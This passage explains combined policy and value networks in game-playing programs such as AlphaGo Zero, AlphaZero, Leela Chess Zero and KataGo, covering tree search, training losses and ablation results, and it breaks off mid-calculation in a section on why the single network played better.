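# Combined policy and value networks in game-playing AI, and what they mean for interpretability

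## Policy, value and search: the parts of a game-playing program

A combined policy and value network is a neural network that takes a position in a board game and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. Many of the strongest programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) pair such a network with a search through possible continuations. The design became prominent in 2017, when the company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero with one network instead of the two used in its earlier Go program, AlphaGo. DeepMind then applied the design to chess and shogi in AlphaZero, and volunteers reproduced AlphaZero for chess as the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela or Lc0.

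These programs also interest researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A combined network uses most of the same layers for two different tasks, choosing a move and judging a position.

### One position, two kinds of judgement

In one four-piece chess position, White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and it is Black's turn. Black can give check by moving the queen to g1, which wins, or to a1, which only draws. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela on this position and millions of other endgames with three or four pieces. They chose such endgames because complete tables of perfect play exist for them, so the right moves are known.

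The policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. In one position with Black to move, Leela's policy wrongly ranked the drawing move, queen to a1 (0.1065), above the winning move, queen to g1 (0.0974), and spread the remaining probability over Black's other moves. The probabilities add up to 1 in every position, even a hopeless one, so they rank the moves but don't show whether the player to move is winning.

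The value is a prediction of the game's result from a position, usually one number between -1 (a loss for the player to move) and +1 (a win). AlphaGo Zero predicted only wins and losses. For AlphaZero, which also played games that can be drawn, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) counts a draw as 0. Leela's network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In the simplest conversion, described in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the search subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get one number. This loses information, because a position with a 30% chance of winning and no risk of losing gets 0.3, the same as one with a 60% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing.

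From Black's side, Leela's value was 0.3477 for the position after queen to g1 and 0.0067 for the position after queen to a1. The value therefore ranked the two moves correctly, although the policy had not. The value of the original position is a single number that doesn't identify a move, so getting this ranking requires making each move on the board and evaluating the resulting position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) use a value to play chess in the same way. They evaluate the position after every legal move and play the move that leaves the opponent worst off. With roughly 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, this takes about 30 evaluations, while a policy needs one.

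Across many positions the two are more closely related than this makes them look. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, define a value function relative to a policy: it is the expected result if both players choose their moves from that policy. For perfect play they give a recursion,

v\*(s) = max over moves a of −v\*(position after a),

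where the minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for whoever moved into it. Someone who had the perfect value of every position could therefore read off the best move everywhere. Nobody has that for the full game of chess or Go. Programs work with estimates of both quantities, and two estimates can contradict each other, as Leela's do in the queen ending.

### Where the numbers come from

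A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The results are the layer's activations. The weights are the network's parameters, and they hold what it has learned. AlphaZero's chess network has 27.6 million parameters. AlphaZero used the same design for all three of its games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games.

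Training means adjusting the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For the value, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player went on to win, the loss is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues took 3.1 million such steps for their largest network, each on a batch of 2,048 positions from games the program had played against itself. The value learned to predict who won those games, and the policy learned to match the move probabilities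 the search produced.

### Tree search

Chess and Go have too many possible lines of play for a program to calculate them all. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns; for Go the figures are about 250 and 150. As Silver and colleagues explained in the 2016 AlphaGo paper, a value reduces the depth of the search, because the program can stop partway down a line and evaluate the position. A policy reduces the breadth, because the program can focus on a few likely moves. AlphaZero, which used both, examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional chess program it defeated, examined about 70 million.

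The method is Monte Carlo tree search. Its name goes back to programs that evaluated positions by playing random games to the end, which AlphaGo Zero no longer did. The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For every move it keeps a probability P from the policy, a count of visits N, and an average value Q over everything the search has seen beyond that move. One pass, or simulation, goes like this:

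1. Select. Starting at the root, follow the move with the highest selection score, then do the same in the next position, until the path reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand. Add that position's legal moves to the tree and store the policy's probability for each as its P.
3. Evaluate. Take the network's value for the new position. A combined network produces this in the same run as the probabilities, so steps 2 and 3 need only one calculation.
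4. Back up. Return along the path, add one visit to each move on it, and average the new value into each Q, with the sign reversed at every turn because the players alternate.

The selection score is

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits),

where "visits" counts visits to the move in question, "total visits" counts visits to all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus. It is large for moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits pile up, so that in a long search Q decides.

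Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 36 visits so far, and c is 1. The square root of 36 is 6, so the bonus for move A is 0.60 × 6 / 25, or 0.144.

| Move | P (policy) | Visits | Q (average value) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.120 | 0.020 |

The next simulation goes to B. Its probability is half of A's, but its average value is higher and the search has visited it less. Suppose this simulation reaches a bad position and returns a value of −0.7. B's average over nine visits drops to 0.10 and its score to about 0.28. A's score rises slightly to about 0.30, now that there are 37 visits in total, so the following simulation goes to A.

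Changing only the policy also changes the outcome. If B had started with a probability of 0.05, its bonus in the table would be 0.033 and its score 0.233, and the search would have visited A even though B had the better average value. A very small probability can keep the search from trying a move for a long time. AlphaZero gives an unvisited move a Q of 0, so a move with a probability of 0.001 depends on the bonus alone for its first visit. With c at 1, the bonus reaches 0.15 (A's average value) only after 22,500 visits to the position. Leela instead gives an unvisited move the average value of its parent position minus a set amount, on the reasoning that untried moves are probably worse than tried ones. To make the search more likely to try such moves during training, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the root.

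In the queen ending, the wrong move had the larger bonus throughout, but the difference in Q outweighed the difference in bonus. After a few simulations, queen to g1 had become the best-evaluated move.

### Three things that pass for the program's choice

People may mean any of three things by the move a program "wants", and the differences matter when explaining its choice.

The raw policy consists of the probabilities the network assigns to moves before any search. Its top move in the table is A, and its top move in the queen ending was the drawing move.

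The search policy is a set of probabilities computed from the visit counts at the root. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is 1, the visit counts in the table (24, 8 and 4) give probabilities of 67%, 22% and 11%. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 100%.

The program chooses its move from the search policy, but does not always play the top move. For variety, AlphaGo Zero drew each of the first 30 moves of its training games at random from this policy with τ at 1, so in the example it would have played a move other than A one time in three. In serious play, programs take the most-visited move. They don't take the move with the highest Q, which in the table is B, because one odd evaluation can easily throw off an average over few visits, and the visit count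 is steadier. The first AlphaGo searched longer when the most-visited move was not the one with the highest Q.

Search usually improves on the raw policy by a wide margin. Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. In 2,055,004 positions with a queen on each side, a strong Leela network made 3,075 mistakes when it played from its raw policy and 36 when it used a search of 400 simulations. Search can also replace the policy's correct move with a wrong one. In one pawn ending, the raw policy slightly favoured the winning move, but the value was higher after a drawing move, and Leela played the drawing move in searches of up to 1,600 simulations. It played the winning move from about 2,700 simulations onward.

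Strength over whole games is usually measured in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences are meaningful. The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score, and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. In the tournament Silver and colleagues ran for the AlphaGo Zero paper, the full program rated 5,185 with five seconds a move. The raw network, which played its most probable move, rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games, but the formula is unreliable for gaps that large. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, is a more informative comparison. With its search running on 176 graphics processors, it rated 3,144, barely above the later network without search.

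The order is similar in chess, where Ruoss and colleagues also rated the value alone, as a player that tries each legal move once. AlphaZero was rated 1,777 with the raw policy, 1,992 with the value alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations. Leela's ratings were 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858. These ratings come from a different pool of players and are not comparable with the Go ratings. The value player outperforms the policy partly because it uses more computation, running the network once for every legal move. The raw policy can still play well, and a bot that uses only Leela's policy has held ratings above 2,600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess. The policy is weaker than the full program because the search adds to the program's strength. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes AlphaZero's policy as just good enough for the search to turn it into strong play.

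The policy and the value are separate outputs, so anyone can print P and Q side by side, as in the table above, and see which one decided a selection. In the first AlphaGo, they also came from separate networks. In a combined network, they share most of the layers (the trunk), and only a few small layers at the end (the heads) belong to one output or the other. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studies how Leela's policy arrives at its moves, and every internal mechanism it reports is in the trunk. This raises the question of whether the computations that produce the policy can be told apart from those that produce the value.

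## Two networks in the first AlphaGo

The policy and value networks in the first AlphaGo shared no parameters. DeepMind trained them on different games, and trained the value network second because it learned from games that a finished policy had played against itself.

### Three stages of training

AlphaGo's training began with imitating human players. Silver and colleagues collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by highly ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. They trained a 13-layer policy network to give a high probability to the move the human had chosen. Its best version ranked the human's move first in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

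That best version was too slow for AlphaGo to use. It had 256 filters (pattern detectors) in each layer and averaged its output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The version in AlphaGo had 192 filters per layer, took about 5 milliseconds and matched the human's move 55.4% of the time. The slow version won 69% of games against the faster one when both played without search, but 5% when both guided AlphaGo's search.

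The second stage started from a copy of the imitation policy and improved it by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of its own actions. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt to a single opponent. The update for each move was

change in parameters ∝ z · (gradient of log p(move)),

where p(move) is the probability the policy gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. A win therefore makes all the winner's moves more probable, including the bad ones. Over many games this evens out, since good moves appear more often in wins. After a day of training and 1.28 million games, this self-play policy beat the imitation policy more than 80% of the time. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source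 Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

In the third stage, the team trained a value network to predict the winner of games in which the self-play policy played both sides. Most of its layers had the same design as the policy network's, but it had separate parameters and output a single number. It also took one extra input, the colour of the player to move.

The team also trained a much simpler rollout policy on human games from another server. Its only inputs were small patterns of stones and a few handcrafted features, and it matched the human's move 24.2% of the time. But it chose a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

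### What each part did during search

The imitation policy supplied the probabilities P in the selection score. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo used the value network and also a rollout, in which the rollout policy quickly played the game to its end for both sides. The search combined the two results:

evaluation = (1 − λ) · (value network's output) + λ · (rollout result).

In the match against Fan Hui, λ was 0.5. If the value network gave 0.4 and the player to move lost the rollout, the evaluation was 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1), or −0.3.

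The two networks ran separately, often at different times. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, two ran the policy network and six ran the value network. The value network evaluated a position soon after the search first reached it. The policy network calculated move probabilities only after about 40 visits, when the search added the position to the tree. A simple pattern-based policy supplied temporary probabilities until the policy network's output arrived.

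The self-play policy was the stronger player, but AlphaGo searched better with the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues suggested that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, worked better in AlphaGo when trained on the self-play policy's games than on the imitation policy's games. The self-play policy therefore chose no moves in the finished program, but it supplied the games used to train the value network.

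Because the parts were separate, the team could remove one and measure the loss in strength. These are the ratings on one machine with five seconds per move:

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes (no search) | No | No | 1,517 |
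| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered the rating most, by 813 points, even though the pattern-based policy took its place. Removing the rollouts lowered it by 713 points, so the value network could not yet fully replace them, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. Still, the version without rollouts rated above Crazy Stone, which had the highest rating of the rival programs in the tournament, 1,929.

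### Why the value network needed its own games

Silver and colleagues tried training the value network on the same human games they had used to train the policy network, but the value network memorised the games.

The 160,000 games contain about 184 positions each. The policy has a separate target for every position, the move that the human played there, while the value has the same target for all 184 positions in a game, the game's result. Consecutive positions also differ by only about one stone. A network can therefore reduce its loss on the value target by memorising who won each training game. This is overfitting, where a network performs well on its training examples but not on others.

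The value network overfit its training data, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games held back for testing. The policy network overfit much less on the same data. The version used in AlphaGo matched the human player's move in 58.0% of training positions and 55.4% of test positions.

The remedy was to take only one position from each game. Doing this with the human games would have left just 160,000 examples, so the team generated more than 30 million new games by self-play. Each game went as follows:

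1. Pick a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. Let the imitation policy play the first U − 1 moves.
3. Play one legal move completely at random.
4. Let the self-play policy play both sides to the end.
5. Keep only the position just after the random move, together with the final result.

The imitation policy and the random move made the positions more varied. The self-play policy made every move after the recorded position, so the game's result was an unbiased sample of how games between two copies of that policy end from there.

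With the self-play data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap between them shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The smaller gap is better evidence of reduced overfitting than the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, because the first test used human games and the second used self-play games, whose results may be easier or harder to predict.

The two networks were therefore trained in very different ways. The policy network used in the search learned to predict the next move from every position in the human games. The value network learned to predict the result from one position per self-play game, and its data could be generated only after the first two training stages were complete. Training the networks separately was the natural choice, although the 2016 paper does not compare this approach with a network that has shared layers.

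Avoiding overfitting did not require two networks. When Silver and colleagues later trained a network on the KGS games for comparison with AlphaGo Zero, they used one network for both policy and value and multiplied the value loss by 0.01. This avoided the overfitting, and the value error was substantially lower than earlier work had reported. They credited both the shared network and the low weight, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

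### Separate parameters, linked judgements

The value network shared no parameters with any policy, but it was trained to predict the results of games between two copies of the self-play policy, so what it learned depended on how that policy played. If a position can be won only through a long sequence that the policy nearly always misses, most training games from such positions end in a loss, and the network learns to rate them as bad. Silver and colleagues treated the network's output as an estimate of the result under perfect play, but this is valid only to the extent that the self-play policy's games resemble perfect play.

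On positions from human expert games, a single evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of averaging 100 rollouts, in which the self-play policy chose every move until the game ended. The network used 15,000 times less computation than the rollouts.

The value network also influenced the policy network's training. On the second pass through the training pipeline, the team replaced the game's result, z, with z − v in the policy's update, where v is the value network's prediction for the position. A win from a position rated 0.9 then changes the policy only slightly, because z − v is 0.1, while a win from a position rated −0.5 changes it much more, because z − v is 1.5. The team reported that this improved performance slightly.

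In the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, the policy network predicted what a strong human would play, while the value network predicted how games between two copies of a different player would end. If the policy network favoured one move and the value network rated the position after another move higher, both predictions could still be correct.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, kept the two networks but trained the value network on different data. According to Silver and colleagues in the AlphaGo Zero paper, the value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo had played using search, rather than from games played by the policy network alone. The team repeated this process several times. Each new value network therefore learned from games in which an earlier value network had helped choose the moves, and it predicted the results of games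 played by the whole program.

The networks in AlphaGo Lee were also larger, with 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and the team trained them for longer. AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739, which is 595 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. This gain cannot be attributed to the new value data alone, because the hardware also changed, from graphics processors to 48 of Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

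### Shared layers in earlier work

Researchers at DeepMind were already using networks that shared layers between a policy and a value. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, a method for learning video games and control tasks, in February 2016, a month after the AlphaGo paper. Three of the paper's eight authors, including David Silver, had also worked on AlphaGo.

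A3C is an actor-critic method, in which the policy (the actor) chooses actions and the value (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow. For Atari games, Mnih and colleagues used a small network whose three hidden layers were shared by two outputs, one for the action probabilities and one for the value. Both outputs learned at the same time from the same few steps of play, without the separate training stages that kept AlphaGo's networks apart. The reward that followed, minus the value's prediction, set the size of the policy's update, much as z − v did on AlphaGo's second pass.

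However, A3C did not use tree search, and its success is weak evidence about whether sharing itself helps. Mnih and colleagues used separate policy and value networks in tasks with moving simulated bodies, and they thought this detail was "unlikely to be crucial".

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration, whose training is closer to AlphaGo Zero's. A tree search finds good moves, a network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search. The paper tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

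The Hex network in the May 2017 version had 13 shared layers and two policy outputs, one for White's moves and one for Black's. It had no value network, and the search evaluated positions with rollouts. The final version, from December 2017, combined a policy and a value in one network. AlphaGo Zero had already appeared by then, so the combined Hex network was a parallel development.

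## One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero calculated its move probabilities and its value with a single network, and almost all of that network's layers served both outputs.

### From board to outputs

The input is a stack of 17 planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of ones and zeros with one entry for every point on the board. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more mark the opponent's stones in the same positions. The last plane is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. Silver and colleagues included the earlier positions because Go forbids repeating a position, so the stones on the board alone don't always determine which moves are legal. They included the colour because White receives extra points for moving second.

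Each layer in the trunk has 256 filters. A filter covers a 3 × 3 patch of the board, and the layer applies it at every point, so each result depends on one point and its eight neighbours. The first layer turns the 17 planes into 256. The smaller version of the network then has 19 residual blocks, and the larger one has 39. A residual block has two layers and adds its input to their result, so the layers only need to learn a correction to that input. Information spreads by one point per layer, so a stone in one corner can affect the results in the opposite corner only after 18 layers.

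At the end of the trunk, each of the 361 points has 256 numbers. Both heads start from these same numbers.

The policy head reduces the 256 numbers at each point to two, using two weighted sums. It then uses all 722 results to compute 362 scores, one for each point and one for passing. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The value head reduces the 256 numbers at each point to one. It feeds the 361 results into a layer of 256 units, combines their outputs into a single number, and uses the tanh function to map that number to between −1 and +1.

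The layer sizes imply the following numbers of weights for the smaller version:

| Part | Layers | Result | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 39 | 256 numbers per point | 22.5 million |
| Policy head | 2 | 362 probabilities | 262,000 |
| Value head | 3 | 1 value | 93,000 |

The trunk therefore holds more than 98% of the weights. At each point, the policy head receives only two weighted sums of the trunk's output and the value head receives only one, so the trunk has to do most of the computation for both.

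### Two targets for every position

The first AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games and its value network from specially generated self-play games. AlphaGo Zero's self-play produced the targets for both outputs together:

1. In each position, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations and converts the visit counts into the search policy, π.
2. It chooses a move from π, plays it, and stores the position with π.
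3. When the game ends, it adds the result z (+1 or −1 for the player to move) to every stored position.

Every stored position then had a target for the policy and a target for the value, which made it convenient to train one network on both. Two separate networks could also learn from the same data, and DeepMind trained such pairs for comparison.

The two targets also described the same player, which was the network combined with its search. π gives the moves this player would choose, and z is the result of a game in which it played both sides. The first AlphaGo's two networks had described different players. In AlphaGo Zero the player was nearly but not exactly the same for both targets, because the network trained on the latest 500,000 games, which several versions of it might have played.

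AlphaGo's value network could memorise its human games because all the positions in a game had the same result. This was still true of AlphaGo Zero's training data, but AlphaGo Zero kept playing new games, 4.9 million in its three-day run, and dropped old ones from the data, so memorising a game helped less.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it as the source of self-play games if it won more than 55% of them. These games tested the policy and the value together, because each new network changed both.

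### One loss for both outputs

The network learned by reducing a single loss,

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the value, p is the list of move probabilities from the policy, and θ stands for all the network's parameters.

(z − v)² is the squared error of the value.

The term −π · log p is the cross-entropy between the search policy π and the raw policy p. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products, and reverses the sign. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often.

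c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c, which was 0.0001. It keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps to prevent overfitting.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The search policy is π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the network's probabilities are p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the network's value is 0.2, and the player to move won the game. The value loss is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. With natural logarithms, the policy loss is

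−(0.7 × log 0.5 + 0.2 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.2) = 0.485 + 0.241 + 0.161 ≈ 0.89.

The policy loss is larger, but training can't remove most of it. Even a policy identical to π would have a loss of 0.80, because π spreads its probability over three moves. Only about 0.09 comes from the mismatch between p and π. The value loss may also be unavoidable. If the player to move wins 60% of games from this position, 0.2 is the best possible prediction, and the loss averages 0.96 over many games. The sizes of the two losses therefore don't indicate how much training can still improve each output.

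Training depends on how the loss changes when an output changes. For the value, the rate of change is −2(z − v), or −1.6, so a small increase in v lowers the loss. Passing this back through the tanh function multiplies it by 1 − v², or 0.96, and gives −1.54. For the policy, the rate of change with respect to each move's score is p − π, which is −0.2 for the most-visited move and +0.1 for each of the others. Training will therefore raise the most-visited move's score and lower the other two.

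Each head passes its error signal back through its own weights, and the signals are added together where the heads meet the trunk. In a simplified example, raising a single activation h at the end of the trunk by 1 raises the value's score (the number before the tanh) by 0.1 and lowers the score of the most-visited move by 0.5. The value head then sends back −1.54 × 0.1 = −0.154, and the policy head sends back −0.2 × −0.5 = +0.100. The sum is −0.054, so training adjusts the trunk to make h larger in this position, which helps the value and slightly hurts the policy.

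Multiplying the value loss by a weight changes the balance:

| Weight on value loss | Signal from value head | Signal from policy head | Sum | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.154 | +0.100 | −0.054 | Up |
| 0.5 | −0.077 | +0.100 | +0.023 | Down |
| 0.01 | −0.002 | +0.100 | +0.098 | Down |

In self-play, Silver and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1, which they considered reasonable because every game result was +1 or −1. With human games, they gave the value loss a weight of only 0.01, so the trunk learned almost entirely from the policy loss, at least for errors of the size in this example.

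No term in the loss compares v with p, so nothing directly pushes the two outputs to agree.

### How much to share

AlphaGo Zero's network shared every layer except the heads. For comparison, DeepMind built two entirely separate networks with 20 blocks each (counting the opening layer as a block), one ending in a policy head and the other in a value head. It trained the pair with the same loss as the combined network, on the final 2 million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. The combined network was the stronger player.

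With two trunks, minimizing the loss splits into two independent problems. The value's error signal never reaches the policy's parameters, so the weight on the value loss no longer affects the policy. In the example above, there would be one activation for the value and another for the policy, and training could move each in the direction that reduced its own output's loss.

A network can also share only its early layers and split well before the end, which is equivalent to having larger heads. In Leela Chess Zero's older convolutional networks, described in its *Neural network topology*, the policy head begins with a layer as wide as those in the trunk. With 256 filters, that layer alone has about 590,000 weights, more than twice as many as AlphaGo Zero's entire policy head. The policy can therefore do more of its calculation in layers that the value doesn't use.

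Blocking an error signal during backpropagation is another way to limit how much one output affects another. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a chess network to predict a value and how large the error in that value would be. When they calculated the loss for the predicted error, they treated the value as a fixed number. Otherwise, the network could have reduced this loss by changing its values to make their errors easier to predict. Blocking the signal where a head meets the trunk would go further, letting the head use the shared layers without altering them.

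### Extra outputs in Hex and Go

DeepMind kept the two outputs and the loss when it extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues changed the method to allow for draws. They also stopped training on rotated and reflected copies of positions, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry of Go, and dropped the 400-game test, so self-play always used the latest parameters.

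In 2018, Gao, Müller and Hayward added a third output head to a Hex network in *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The new head predicts a value for every legal move. With only two heads, a search has to run the network on a new position to get its value, but the third head provides an estimate when the network runs on the previous position. Their search could therefore use that estimate at first and run the network on a position only after ten visits.

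Training the third head required extra targets, because a game record shows the result of only one move in each position. Gao and colleagues treated the games as if both sides had played perfectly. If the player to move lost, they assumed that every other move would have lost too. They also added a penalty for disagreement between the two kinds of value,

(lowest q + v)²,

where q is the value after a move, seen from the opponent's side. The best move is the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest q, so v should be the negative of that number. If v is 0.4 and the lowest q is −0.1, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. The penalty involves only the two value outputs and leaves out the policy.

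The third head's predictions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary value head, and adding it barely changed how well the policy predicted moves. It did make the search faster, with simulations averaging 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for a two-headed program that ran the network on every new position. With ten seconds per move, the three-headed program won 64.1% of its games against the two-headed one. Gao and colleagues also tried averaging v with the negative of the lowest q when evaluating a position. The modified program won 58.2% of its games against the unmodified one, but it won only 68.8% against an older program, MoHex-CNN, compared with 73.5% for the unmodified version.

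KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, uses extra outputs mainly to speed up learning. Its policy and value heads are much like AlphaGo Zero's, but each makes additional predictions. The policy head also predicts the opponent's reply, and the value head also predicts the final score and the ownership of each point, meaning which player will control it at the end of the game. The result of a game is a single number that doesn't show where on the board the game was won or lost. Ownership gives the trunk a separate target for each point, so a group of stones that later dies produces an error signal at the points where it stood.

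KataGo's heads also differ from AlphaGo Zero's in how they combine information from across the board. AlphaGo Zero's heads have a separate weight for every point, so they work only on a 19 × 19 board. KataGo's heads use methods such as averaging over the whole board, which don't depend on board size, so one network can play on boards of different sizes.

### Leela's heads

Leela's design is based on AlphaZero's, with changes to both the heads and the trunk. In its convolutional networks, the policy covers 1,858 possible chess moves, and the search ignores the illegal ones. The value head reduces its input to 128 numbers, then uses them to compute the probabilities of a win, draw and loss.

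Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020) introduced the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. In a completely winning position, many moves have a value close to 1, so the value barely distinguishes quick wins from slow ones, and the program may shuffle its pieces without making progress. The developers hoped the new prediction would reduce shuffling and help the program manage its time. Lc0's documentation still lists the moves-left head alongside the policy and the value.

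A larger change to the trunk began in 2022, when Leela switched from convolutional networks to transformers, the type of network used in large language models (Chessprogramming wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*). Leela's transformers keep a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and in every layer an operation called attention lets each square take in information from any other. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), this suits chess because a bishop can move from h8 to a1 in one turn, while a convolutional network needs at least seven steps to carry information that far. The raw policy of BT4, then the strongest transformer, was nearly 300 Elo stronger than that of Leela's best convolutional network, and BT4 used fewer parameters and less computation.

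Changes to a shared trunk can improve both outputs. Monroe and Chalmers used a network with 6 million parameters to compare ways of representing how squares relate to one another. Replacing a simpler method that only labels each square with their best method raised the policy's accuracy from 57.44% to 59.27% and the value's from 89.11% to 89.53%.

The transformer's policy head treats each move as a pair of squares, a start and a destination. It calculates two lists of numbers for each square, one for its role as a start and one for its role as a destination. To score a move, it multiplies the corresponding numbers in the starting square's start list and the destination square's destination list, then adds up the products. This gives 64 × 64, or 4,096, scores, plus extra ones for promoting a pawn. The value head doesn't need this detail about individual squares. In the latest published design,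 described by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) in *Chessformer*, it averages the trunk's results over all 64 squares before calculating the probabilities of a win, draw and loss. They report that the new architecture added more than 100 Elo to Leela's strength, though this figure covers changes to the trunk as well as the heads.

The networks also train on more targets than they need for play. Following Wu's work on KataGo, Monroe and Chalmers added several to speed up learning:

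| Target | What the network predicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The move probabilities from self-play | 1 |
| Soft policy | The same probabilities, made more even | 8 |
| Result | Win, draw or loss | 1 |
| Value | The estimate of the result recorded during self-play | 1 |
| Value error | The squared error of the predicted value | 1 |
| Value category | The range that the self-play estimate falls in | 0.1 (largest network only) |

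The soft policy uses a temperature of 4. This would turn the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the earlier example into about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, so less-visited moves count for more. Its loss term has eight times the weight of the ordinary policy's, but Monroe and Chalmers note that it still contributes little to the total loss because the high temperature reduces it. Another value head predicts an average of the self-play estimates over the next several moves, which gives the trunk a target closer in time than the end of the game.

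The term "raw policy" is ambiguous when a network has several policy heads. BT4 and its predecessor BT3 allow more than one, and Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) used a policy head called "optimistic" to test BT4 on chess puzzles. Anyone describing which moves such a network rates highest has to specify the head.

Small changes to a position can shift the policy and the value together. In one game against Stockfish, Leela played Black and trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4. For the position before that move, Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave the pawn move a probability of 37%, more than any other move, and gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 5.6% chance of losing. When they removed White's pawn on b2, the rook could no longer be trapped. The probability of the pawn move fell to 4.76% and Black's chance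 of winning fell to 17.1%, even though White had one pawn fewer. Both outputs seemed to depend on the trap, but two separate networks could have responded in the same way.

Leela's users can also test each output without the other. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* lists a "policyhead" mode, which plays the policy's top move, and a "valuehead" mode, which plays the move with the best value. When both modes use the same network, any difference in their moves comes from the outputs and how the program uses them.

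## Why the single network played better

AlphaGo Zero combined the policy and value networks that AlphaGo Lee kept separate, and it used residual blocks instead of plain convolutional layers. To measure the effect of each change, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks with all four combinations.

### Four designs, one set of games

| Design | Trunks | Layers per trunk | Trunk layers run per position |
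|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, convolutional (as in AlphaGo Lee) | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Combined, convolutional | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Separate, residual | 2 | 39 | 78 |
| Combined, residual (as in AlphaGo Zero) | 1 | 39 | 39 |

All four networks learned from the same 2 million self-play games with the same loss, which weighted policy and value equally. Each then guided AlphaGo Zero's search in games against the others, with five seconds per move. The team also tested the networks on games between human professionals, measuring how often the policy's top move matched the professional's and how far the value was from the game's result.

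Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo, and combining the policy and the value added about 600 more. By the Elo formula, a 600-point lead gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 0.97,

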